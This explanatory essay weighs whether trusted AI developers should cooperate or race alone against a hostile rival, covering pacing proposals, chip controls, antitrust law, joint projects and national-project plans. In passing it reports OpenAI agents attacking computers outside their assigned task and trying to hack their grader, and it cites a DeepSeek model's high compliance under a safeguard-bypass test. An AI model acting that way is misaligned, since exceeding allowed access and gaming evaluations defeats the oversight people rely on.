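# Racing together or alone: whether cooperation among trusted developers keeps a hostile actor from leading in a dangerous technology

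## The question and the two risks it sets against each other

In a development race, several actors compete to be the first to build a technology, and being first brings a large advantage. Companies race for patents, and states have raced for weapons. Some technologies endanger everyone, including the winner, when their builders hurry. Racers then face a problem that ordinary competitors do not, because while they spend time making the technology safe, someone else may build it first.

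The dispute concerns developers who more or less trust one another and all fear a rival outside their group. Some people think these developers should pool their efforts or agree on a common pace, stay ahead of the rival, and use part of their lead to work on safety. Others reply that a single developer moves faster and keeps its secrets better. A third group thinks any race meant to shut the rival out is self-defeating, and wants either to include the rival in the arrangement or to have everyone stop. The question arose in the 1940s with the atomic bomb. Most current writing on it is about artificial intelligence (AI), especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match the most competent humans in every kind of mental work.

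People are debating the question in late 2026 because AI systems have begun to help build their own successors, and development has sped up. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities, and the heads of several other American AI firms soon backed him, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead over China, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026).

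### Terms and levels

The leader in a race is the actor that is ahead, and a laggard is one that is behind. The lead is the leader's margin over the next actor, measured in months or capability. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead with no final goal. They still have an incentive to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

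A trusted developer is a company or state that the speaker expects to build the technology carefully and not to use it for domination. Officials in Washington and Beijing would therefore name different developers. A coalition is a group of trusted developers that pool work, share safeguards or accept the same limits without the hostile rival. An agreement that includes the rival is not a coalition in this sense and has to be justified separately.

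Pacing means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei states that model training would continue, but companies would take adequate time to safeguard their models and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A common rule is a single limit on speed or risk that binds every developer in a group. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to others by publication, copying, theft or independent discovery, and it can shrink a lead that a developer was counting on.

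All of this happens both between companies and between states. Companies in one country answer to courts and regulators, so their government can impose a common rule and punish whoever breaks it. But Amodei notes that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. States have no authority above them and must check on one another themselves.

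The stakes also differ for firms and states. The players in Fudenberg and Koh's model are two profit-seeking firms, and a rival's progress hurts a firm only by lowering its profits. A state that falls behind may fear for its independence. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but that is a conjecture, and extending a finding about firms to governments requires a separate argument. American companies also race one another while their government worries about China, so a truce that seems prudent to two companies can seem to the White House to benefit China.

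### Four forms of cooperation

Trusted developers can cooperate in at least four ways, and these have very different effects on speed.

Trusted developers can merge into one project, with a single staff, budget and chain of command. Britain and the United States combined much of their work on the atomic bomb this way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical model of an AI race, recommends encouraging groups to merge, because fewer competitors means less danger in most of the cases it examines. It is unclear whether a merged project would be faster or slower than its best member working alone, since it has more people and machines but also more people to consult.

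Developers can also stay separate and share only their safety work, such as test methods, accident reports and techniques for keeping a system under control. This slows them down little and makes whoever finishes first more likely to know how to build the technology safely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes this second point in favour of collaboration that extends to China. But some knowledge about safety is also knowledge about how to build a more capable system.

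A common speed limit is more demanding. In an example from Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger new model to improve later models. This limit leaves the order among the members roughly unchanged because they all wait, but it shrinks their lead over the outsider, which does not.

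That explains the appeal of joint denial, in which the members together withhold the inputs their rival needs. Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one), as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Denial needs cooperation because one member that keeps selling can undo it. It is the only one of the four that works by slowing the rival down, and advocates of a speed limit often want it alongside the limit.

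Askell and colleagues say that companies "cooperate" when each maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, expecting the others to do the same. They can still compete for customers and research results, and only a merger would require them to stop competing.

### Disaster and a hostile leader

In this debate, a disaster is serious harm to everyone from a technology that was not made safe enough, whoever built it. In AI, the usual example is a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and can no longer stop it from pursuing. A hostile leader is an actor that gets the technology first and would use it against the others. The harm then comes from the owner's use of a technology that works as the owner wishes. Writers on AI often speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority great enough for its holder to take control of everyone else.

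Reducing one danger can increase the other because time and resources spent on safety are not spent on building the technology first. Askell and colleagues list the costs of safety, including careful data selection, testing, research into a system's social effects, and delaying a release or abandoning a project that fails its tests. Armstrong and colleagues model the trade-off with teams that each have a capability c and choose a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that raises its safety level by 0.1 lowers its chance of causing a disaster if it wins by ten percentage points, but it also lowers its score by 0.1, which may be enough to lose.

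The pressure to race exists even when every racer would prefer a slower pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), two philosophers who oppose racing, present their opponents' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma in *Against racing to AGI*. If neither of two actors races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each actor gets more by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. A coalition is supposed to remove this dilemma among its members, but it does not remove the dilemma between them and the outsider.

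A group that slows down to avoid a disaster gives the rival a better chance of leading, while a developer that sprints to keep the rival from leading takes a greater risk of causing a disaster itself. People who speak of trading safety against security tend to overlook that the rival can also cause a disaster. Any chance of leading that a cautious group gives up goes to the rival, whose own risk of causing a disaster offsets part of the safety the group gained by slowing down.

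### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented only to show how the calculation works. A disaster counts as a loss of 1, a hostile leader without a disaster as a loss of v, and a trusted developer winning safely as a loss of 0. A plan's expected loss is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a trusted developer racing alone leaves the hostile actor a 10% chance of winning and has a 30% risk of causing a disaster if it wins. A slower coalition of trusted developers leaves the hostile actor a 30% chance of winning and has a 20% risk of causing a disaster if it wins. If the hostile actor wins, the risk of disaster is 30% in either case.

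With the lone sprinter, the sprinter causes a disaster with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the rival causes one with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, for a total of 0.30. The rival wins without a disaster with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The expected loss is therefore 0.30 + 0.07v.

With the coalition, the members cause a disaster with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the rival causes one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for a total of 0.23. The rival wins without a disaster with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The expected loss is therefore 0.23 + 0.21v.

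Compared with the sprinter, the coalition lowers the probability of disaster by 0.07 and raises the probability of a hostile leader by 0.14. It is the better plan only if living under a hostile leader is less than half as bad as a disaster (v < 0.5). At v = 0.2, the losses are 0.314 for the sprinter and 0.272 for the coalition. At v = 0.8, they are 0.356 and 0.398, so the sprinter is better.

The quantity v is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, or how much an actor loses when another wins safely. Their scale runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They leave aside values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return in an AI race and lead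 officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology. In the example, an official who puts v at 1 accepts a risk of that size by choosing the sprinter, which has a 30% chance of disaster.

The threshold of 0.5 is fragile. Each row of the table below changes one invented number and leaves the others alone.

| What changes | Loss, lone sprinter | Loss, coalition | Coalition is better if |
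|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 + 0.07v | 0.23 + 0.21v | v is below 0.5 |
| Coalition leaves the rival a 20% chance, not 30% | 0.30 + 0.07v | 0.22 + 0.14v | v is below about 1.14 |
| Coalition's own disaster risk is 25%, not 20% | 0.30 + 0.07v | 0.265 + 0.21v | v is below 0.25 |
| Rival's disaster risk is 60%, not 30% | 0.33 + 0.04v | 0.32 + 0.12v | v is below 0.125 |

If the coalition loses only half as much ground to the rival, it is the better choice even for someone who thinks a hostile leader is as bad as a disaster. If its slower pace adds only half as much safety, most people who fear the rival at all will prefer to sprint. A careless rival also strengthens the case for sprinting, for reasons that have little to do with domination, because the slower plan gives the developer most likely to cause a disaster a better chance of leading. If joint denial or pooled effort kept the rival's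 chance at 10%, the coalition would be the better choice at every value of v.

### The inputs in dispute

Much of the disagreement between the schools is about the inputs to this sum, including the size of v. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to AGI: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who obtains that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or is likely to. The middle two are claims about v. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring complete domination over the losers, and if they are right, v is smaller than advocates of racing suppose. Amodei wants to slow down, but he writes in his November essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He seems to put v high and to expect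 that slowing down need not mean losing the lead.

The safety gained from a slower pace is just as uncertain. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Another argument is that slowing down adds rather little safety, because safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to work with, so delaying the technology also delays their research.

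How much lead a developer loses by slowing down depends partly on what the rival does. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, holds that the loss need not be large, though the deal it proposes includes Chinese restraint. The example's least realistic feature may be that it treats the rival's conduct as fixed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep describing a race. In that case the sprinter's 10% is too optimistic, because the sprint would make the rival faster.

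Finally, the example assigns no harm to a safe win by a trusted developer. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. Anyone who shares that worry has to assign some harm to a safe win, which the lone sprinter achieves with probability 0.63 and the coalition with probability 0.56. If the harm is 0.1 in both cases, the threshold for v rises from 0.5 to 0.55. It rises further if power held by one developer is more dangerous than power shared by several.

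## The case for a coalition of trusted developers

In the worked example, the coalition was the better plan at every value of v if it could hold the rival's chance of winning to 10%. People who favour a coalition argue that trusted developers can do this while working more carefully. The developers would agree not to race one another and spend the time they gain on safety. They would keep the rival behind by pooling resources and jointly withholding what it needs. They would also share the benefits widely enough that other countries want to join and the rival has less reason to hold out.

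### A truce among friends

A leading developer feels the most pressure from its closest competitor, which is often an ally. Suppose an American AI company is one month ahead of another American company and eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor. Acting alone, it can spend at most a month on extra safety work before it loses first place. If the two American companies agree to wait, they can use several months of their existing lead for safety work and still be ahead of the Chinese company.

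According to Askell and colleagues, when one company in that rivalry cuts its safety spending to move faster, the others follow, and all end up in roughly the same positions as before but with riskier systems. Drug companies also profit from being early, but they avoid this spiral, most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe products expensive for them.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The charter left the details to individual agreements but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Such a promise would end the race just when the runner-up is most tempted to neglect safety. However, it binds only OpenAI, which also decides whether another project qualifies.

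A year later, Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, looked for less drastic remedies. They named five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: the companies trust one another, they gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they lose a lot if nobody does, a company loses little by cooperating when others don't, and it gains little by cheating on a partner that cooperates.

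A short calculation shows how these conditions fit together. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. A company gets R if both cooperate, P if neither does, S if it cooperates alone and T if it alone defects. Cooperating then pays better than defecting when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0 and T = 4, and no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice. Suppose that fines or lost customers reduce T, the reward for cheating on a partner, to 2. Cooperation is then better if p, the probability that the partner cooperates, is above two-thirds. If a company can also discover quickly that its partner has cheated, and resume work before it falls far behind, S, its payoff when cheated, might rise to 1, and p need only be above one-half. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the more detailed plans for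 a coalition rely on inspection and penalties as well as goodwill.

Askell and colleagues suggest remedies that affect the same quantities. They want companies to correct false beliefs about AI development, collaborate on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward adherence to safety standards. Oversight raises p, for example, because a company that can see its competitors' precautions has less to guess about. One precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plant operators inspect one another's practices and share the best of them. But if AI advanced in one sudden leap, companies would have weaker incentives to cooperate, because their situation would be closer to a single round than a repeated game.

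### Keeping the rival behind

A truce among companies fails if the outsider catches up while they wait, so states have to hold the outsider back. Their main instrument is control over advanced computer chips. O'Keefe (2024) calculates in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the lithography machines needed to make them. Because no one country controls every stage, these states have to act together to deny the outsider access to chips.

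In *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that developers denied chips cannot easily make up for them with clever engineering, because they need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Better models then help to build their successors, so an advantage in chips compounds. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

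Anthropic uses two scenarios for 2028 to show how policy could affect the American lead in AI. In one, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and curbs unauthorised distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, these routes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces and wins customers abroad with cheap systems. Chinese researchers are talented in both scenarios, and the difference comes from how much American technology they can get. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends.

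Amodei had already described the strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he called it an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering the technology's benefits to a growing number of countries that supported it. Its adversaries would become more isolated until they were also better off accepting the offer than competing.

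Military superiority is a large part of this plan, which goes well beyond a truce. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggests why he thinks it matters. A country three years behind in powerful AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Someone who believes this will put a high value on v and want a coalition that can defend its members as well as agree on safety tests.

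### Spending the lead on safety

A lead helps only if its holder uses it. Askell and colleagues pointed out that a narrow gap encourages companies to hurry, and Anthropic applies the same reasoning to governments. If Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without adequate testing, and officials will hesitate to impose rules that might slow the companies down. On this view, a larger lead and stricter safety standards support each other.

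Anthropic adds that the risk of disaster depends on who leads. In 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any results of safety evaluations. When the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. These figures measure resistance to misuse and are weak evidence of whether anyone could lose control of a more advanced system. If they do indicate general carelessness, they count against any plan that lets China gain ground, as the last row of the earlier table showed. A coalition avoids that objection only if it keeps China behind while its members slow down.

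Amodei expects extra time to be much more valuable to safety researchers now than it would have been in 2023. He thinks a pause then would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

### Sharing the benefits

Countries outside the coalition could undercut it by welcoming developers who want looser rules. O'Keefe's plan therefore combines three commitments. Each member regulates the most advanced AI at home to a common safety standard, the states that gain most from AI share its benefits, and all members keep outsiders from undermining the arrangement, chiefly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. The shared benefits compensate countries for the burden of regulation, and the export controls penalize those that stay outside and ignore the rules.

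Under this plan, a central organisation would set standards and member states would write them into their own laws. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and a state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software. Poorer countries could choose among subsidised access to AI systems, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity and cash. O'Keefe warns that a country might accept such help and then leave with what it had received. This is a particular danger with chips and with model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has the weights can use them to run the model.

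Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds mutual defence and a test of how governments treat their own people. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, align their safety rules, and help one another adopt AI in medicine and other fields. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards. Each state would keep authority over its own affairs.

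Growth of this kind is supposed to change the rival's motives as well as its resources. A government that expects a foreign AI lead to end in its own subjugation will take almost any risk to avoid losing. If it believes it can have cheap medicines, trade and security without winning, it loses less by coming second. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a credible offer of these benefits lowers the rival's enmity. The rival also has fewer partners, because countries that might have bought its technology already have a better offer. Anthropic expects the American lead to attract allies, which would in turn enlarge the market and the lead.

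### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei combined the truce between companies with the coalition of states. He was reacting to the recent acceleration and to an incident in which a group of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computers outside their assigned task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

His first step is for each leading company to give evaluators from an outside organisation, such as the AI testing group METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models and the finished products. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks. This step doesn't slow any company down by itself, but it lets competitors check a later promise to slow down. That raises p in the calculation above and limits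 what an honest company loses if another company cheats.

Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei expects good practices to spread partly through competition for staff. He describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, in a passage from his November essay quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

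In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, which gives the truce the common rule it needs. Amodei would rather have governments impose this rule. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile column in The American Conservative, quotes him as calling regulation of all leading American developers the most effective method, since it also covers companies that are unwilling to cooperate. A voluntary agreement could start sooner, but any company that refused to join could exploit the others' restraint.

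The third step is an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement that Amodei imagines, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level would limit how fast AI improves itself, modeled on the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The third step is the only one that addresses the prisoner's dilemma that remains between the coalition and its rival. Amodei does not insist on completing the steps in order and thinks some will be much harder than others. Until the third step succeeds, the plan depends on joint denial to protect the lead while companies slow down.

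### Why a truce may need a change in the law

American companies may need government help with the second step because competition law treats many agreements between rivals as harmful. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an exemption that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on how fast they develop AI.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains the legal difficulty with a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing a justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

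The legal risk grows as the pause becomes more effective. If each company decides to stop under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute, but no company can count on the others to stop. A formal contract with notification duties, inspections and penalties provides that assurance, but it also gives a court clear evidence of an agreement. Felstead finds an intermediate design easier to defend, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which tests models for dangerous abilities and triggers pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would hold back another company's products.

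Even a court that agreed to weigh benefits against harms might refuse to count safety as a benefit. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that lost such a case could owe three times the damages they had caused. Federal agencies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance, but state attorneys general could still sue. A law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability would solve most of the problem, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

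### Designs for a joint project

The approaches discussed so far keep the developers separate, but some proposals would have allied states build advanced AI together. The most detailed one borrows from Intelsat, the international organisation that created the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes Intelsat's history.

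In the early 1960s, the United States had the money and technology to build a global satellite communications network alone. It chose a joint system because it wanted to win over developing countries in its contest with the Soviet Union, and imposing a purely American network would have undermined that aim. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to create Intelsat. Members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites, while an American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired others to build the equipment. Intelsat reached every continent by 1969. The Soviet Union launched a competing system in 1971, but it stayed small.

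Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model. The founding members would be nine countries that already share intelligence or supply essential parts of the chip industry. They would contract the work to one or more AI companies and ban the most advanced training runs outside the project. The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Intelsat under the 1964 agreements | Forethought's proposal for AGI |
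|---|---|---|
| Founding members | United States, European countries, Canada, Japan, Australia | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany |
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, with a minimum of 50.5% | 52% |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5% from others, or 8.5% on some questions after 60 days of deadlock | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founding members |
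| Benefits to members | Satellite service, returns on investment, technical information | Returns on investment, influence over decisions, the right to buy advanced chips |
| Other countries | New members could join but held at most 17% of votes together | They can buy into the project, or share 10% of its equity if they stop training the most advanced models |

Under the proposal, the United States could settle ordinary questions by itself. On major questions, such as when to release a model or what principles should govern its behaviour, it would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. The others could not overrule it, because together they would have only 48% of the votes. To stop the United States from seizing the project once the project had succeeded, half of the computing power would be in other member countries, and every founder's leaders would have access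 to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders.

Countries that stayed out but stopped training the most advanced models would get their share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that refused to stop would lose all AI-related trade with members. China would not be a founder, but the project would encourage it to join, and would no longer be a coalition if China did.

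Forethought wants the project to train models with perhaps three or ten times as much computing power as anyone would otherwise use. This would bring AGI sooner but put the project far enough ahead to stop for months at dangerous points. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a related design, a US-led partnership of companies and governments that members would join mainly for access to advanced chips.

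Intelsat is evidence that a dominant country will sometimes give allies a real say in a strategic technology. The terms can also change, as they did when the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. Intelsat is weaker evidence about a dangerous race, because nobody feared that a communications satellite would escape its makers' control, and Forethought acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses.

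### What the case assumes

The argument holds only if several conditions are all met at the same time. Members must be able to recognise trustworthy partners and detect cheating before it harms them much. Chip controls and security must slow the rival by more than the members slow themselves, even if the rival steals models, buys smuggled chips or builds its own. The resulting lead must be long enough for useful safety research, and members must use it for that research instead of for new products or weapons.

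The offer to outsiders also has to be generous enough to attract them without giving a future defector the means to compete. The rival must expect to gain more from the offer than from racing harder, which is difficult when the coalition is also seeking military superiority over it. O'Keefe's plan also probably works best if private companies do most of the advanced development and the members' own governments regulate them in good faith, but a government worried about national security may regulate its leading companies lightly or start building the technology itself.

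## The case for one leader acting alone

Partners in a coalition have to agree on decisions, keep shared secrets and honour limits that each could gain by breaking. Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would need the votes of at least five of the eight other founders before the project could release a model, whereas a developer with one chain of command could decide the same day.

Each partner also gives a rival another place to steal from. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine member states has a 5% chance per year of leaking the project's key methods, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%, compared with 5% for a state working alone. A large national project also employs many people who could leak, but a lone leader chooses all of its own staff and guards.

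A lone leader also doesn't have to estimate p, the probability that its partners will cooperate, because it has no partners who could cheat it or veto its plans. If it builds a very large lead, it can slow down for safety without asking anyone. Some advocates want this leader to be a government and others a company. The best-known government plan includes allies under American direction.

### A national project

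In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a race to AGI the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The Commission advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, and all 12 members approved the report. The Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the American effort to build the atomic bomb. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders manufacturers fill first.

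Both measures are meant to increase speed, because the Commission believes some technologies give a lasting advantage to whoever leads in them first. It expects such a lead to tip the balance of power for decades. It also wants like-minded countries to help hold China back by aligning their trade and investment policies, but it favours a national programme for building AGI.

SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from a Washington think tank, adds that China has at least two national programmes openly aimed at AGI while the United States has none. This is weak evidence that China is racing to build AGI, since SCSP describes one of them as dedicated to safe and controllable systems.

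Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had already described a national project in much more detail in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In chapter IV, *The Project*, he predicts that the leading American AI companies will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led effort by 2027 or 2028. They might work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

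Aschenbrenner calls this mainly a forecast, but he also defends it. He thinks superintelligence will be a weapon, at least at first, and belongs under the same chain of command as nuclear weapons. A chief executive who controlled it alone might be able to overthrow the government. He doubts that any private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights. That would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres, much of which only a government can provide.

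Aschenbrenner's safety argument is about decisions made under pressure. Suppose tests of a new system give ambiguous results and a three-month delay would settle the doubt, but intelligence then arrives that China has stolen the previous model and is racing ahead with it. Aschenbrenner expects regulators to be too slow to make this choice, and competing companies would have to coordinate before any of them could safely wait. A single command could weigh the danger of an unsafe system against the danger of China taking the lead, and act.

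Aschenbrenner wants allies to join under American leadership, including Britain for its AI researchers, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. Such a promise gives a partner a veto, which a leader acting strictly alone would avoid, but Aschenbrenner considers it a useful check on American power. Other countries, including non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

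In another chapter, *the free world must prevail*, he explains why he wants a large lead. If the lead is two months, he expects the United States to rush from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI without stopping. If it is two years, the country could use part of the lead for safety, for example by delaying for six months or moving much of its computing power to safety research.

Aschenbrenner does not expect a treaty to provide that time. The Cold War arms agreements of the 1980s left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could win by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly breaks an agreement could win, and both sides know it. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. Under that deal, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in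 exchange for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would be competent. A single command can move fast only once the people in charge decide to act, and American officials were slow to act before the Manhattan Project began. Aschenbrenner notes that they made the physicist Enrico Fermi wait months for $6,000 of research money and spent months ignoring a British conclusion that a bomb was inevitable.

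Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have so far done worse than his technical ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that by May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. Some of these forecasts have deadlines as late as 2028 and could still come true. Dubach's more serious objection is to the atomic analogy. Bomb makers needed uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and governments could control both. But anyone who steals model weights can copy them without limit, so a single theft could wipe out a lead that cost trillions.

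### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

President Trump used these words in September 2026 to reject Amodei's call for a slowdown (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has ample power over the companies. Later that month, according to the news agency IANS, he predicted that there would be a winner, a loser and probably no second place.

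Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise said on 8 September, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He later told a House committee that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

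These statements put v, the loss from a hostile leader, at about 1. In the worked example, sprinting alone is then the better plan, unless the coalition gives up only half as much ground to the rival. Amodei shares the fear of a Chinese lead but still wants companies to slow down together, so that fear alone doesn't settle whether to cooperate. Opponents of a slowdown also have to show that it would lose too much ground.

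Bessent argued, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument against a moratorium and hurried legislation, and said he would rather the companies take the lead on safety.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the United States could lose either by reaching superintelligence second or by losing the market for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Leavy expects Amodei's plan to stifle American open-weight models because it calls for an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, and nobody can withdraw a model that strangers have already copied. China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months, and developing countries are starting to build on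 Chinese systems. However, downloads measure popularity, and a country could dominate this market without being close to superintelligence.

The two routes to victory also require opposite policies. Leavy wants American models to spread, and Bessent has called for more open models so that a few large companies don't control the field. Aschenbrenner wants to lock up the most advanced models because China could take anything published and build on it with less caution. He would allow open release only for models a couple of years behind the best.

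### A careful company at the front

Amodei's plan for pacing depends on agreements, but he helped found Anthropic on the idea that one company could make the industry safer by its own conduct, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A careful company publishes safety techniques that its competitors can adopt. Its responsible practices attract staff and sometimes customers, which gives competitors a reason to match them. It also publishes detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. None of this requires an agreement between competitors, so it avoids the antitrust problem that a joint pause raises.

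Amodei says the phrase means that Anthropic should show that careful development can succeed commercially, not that it should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A company has more influence on its competitors when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and he believes its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes.

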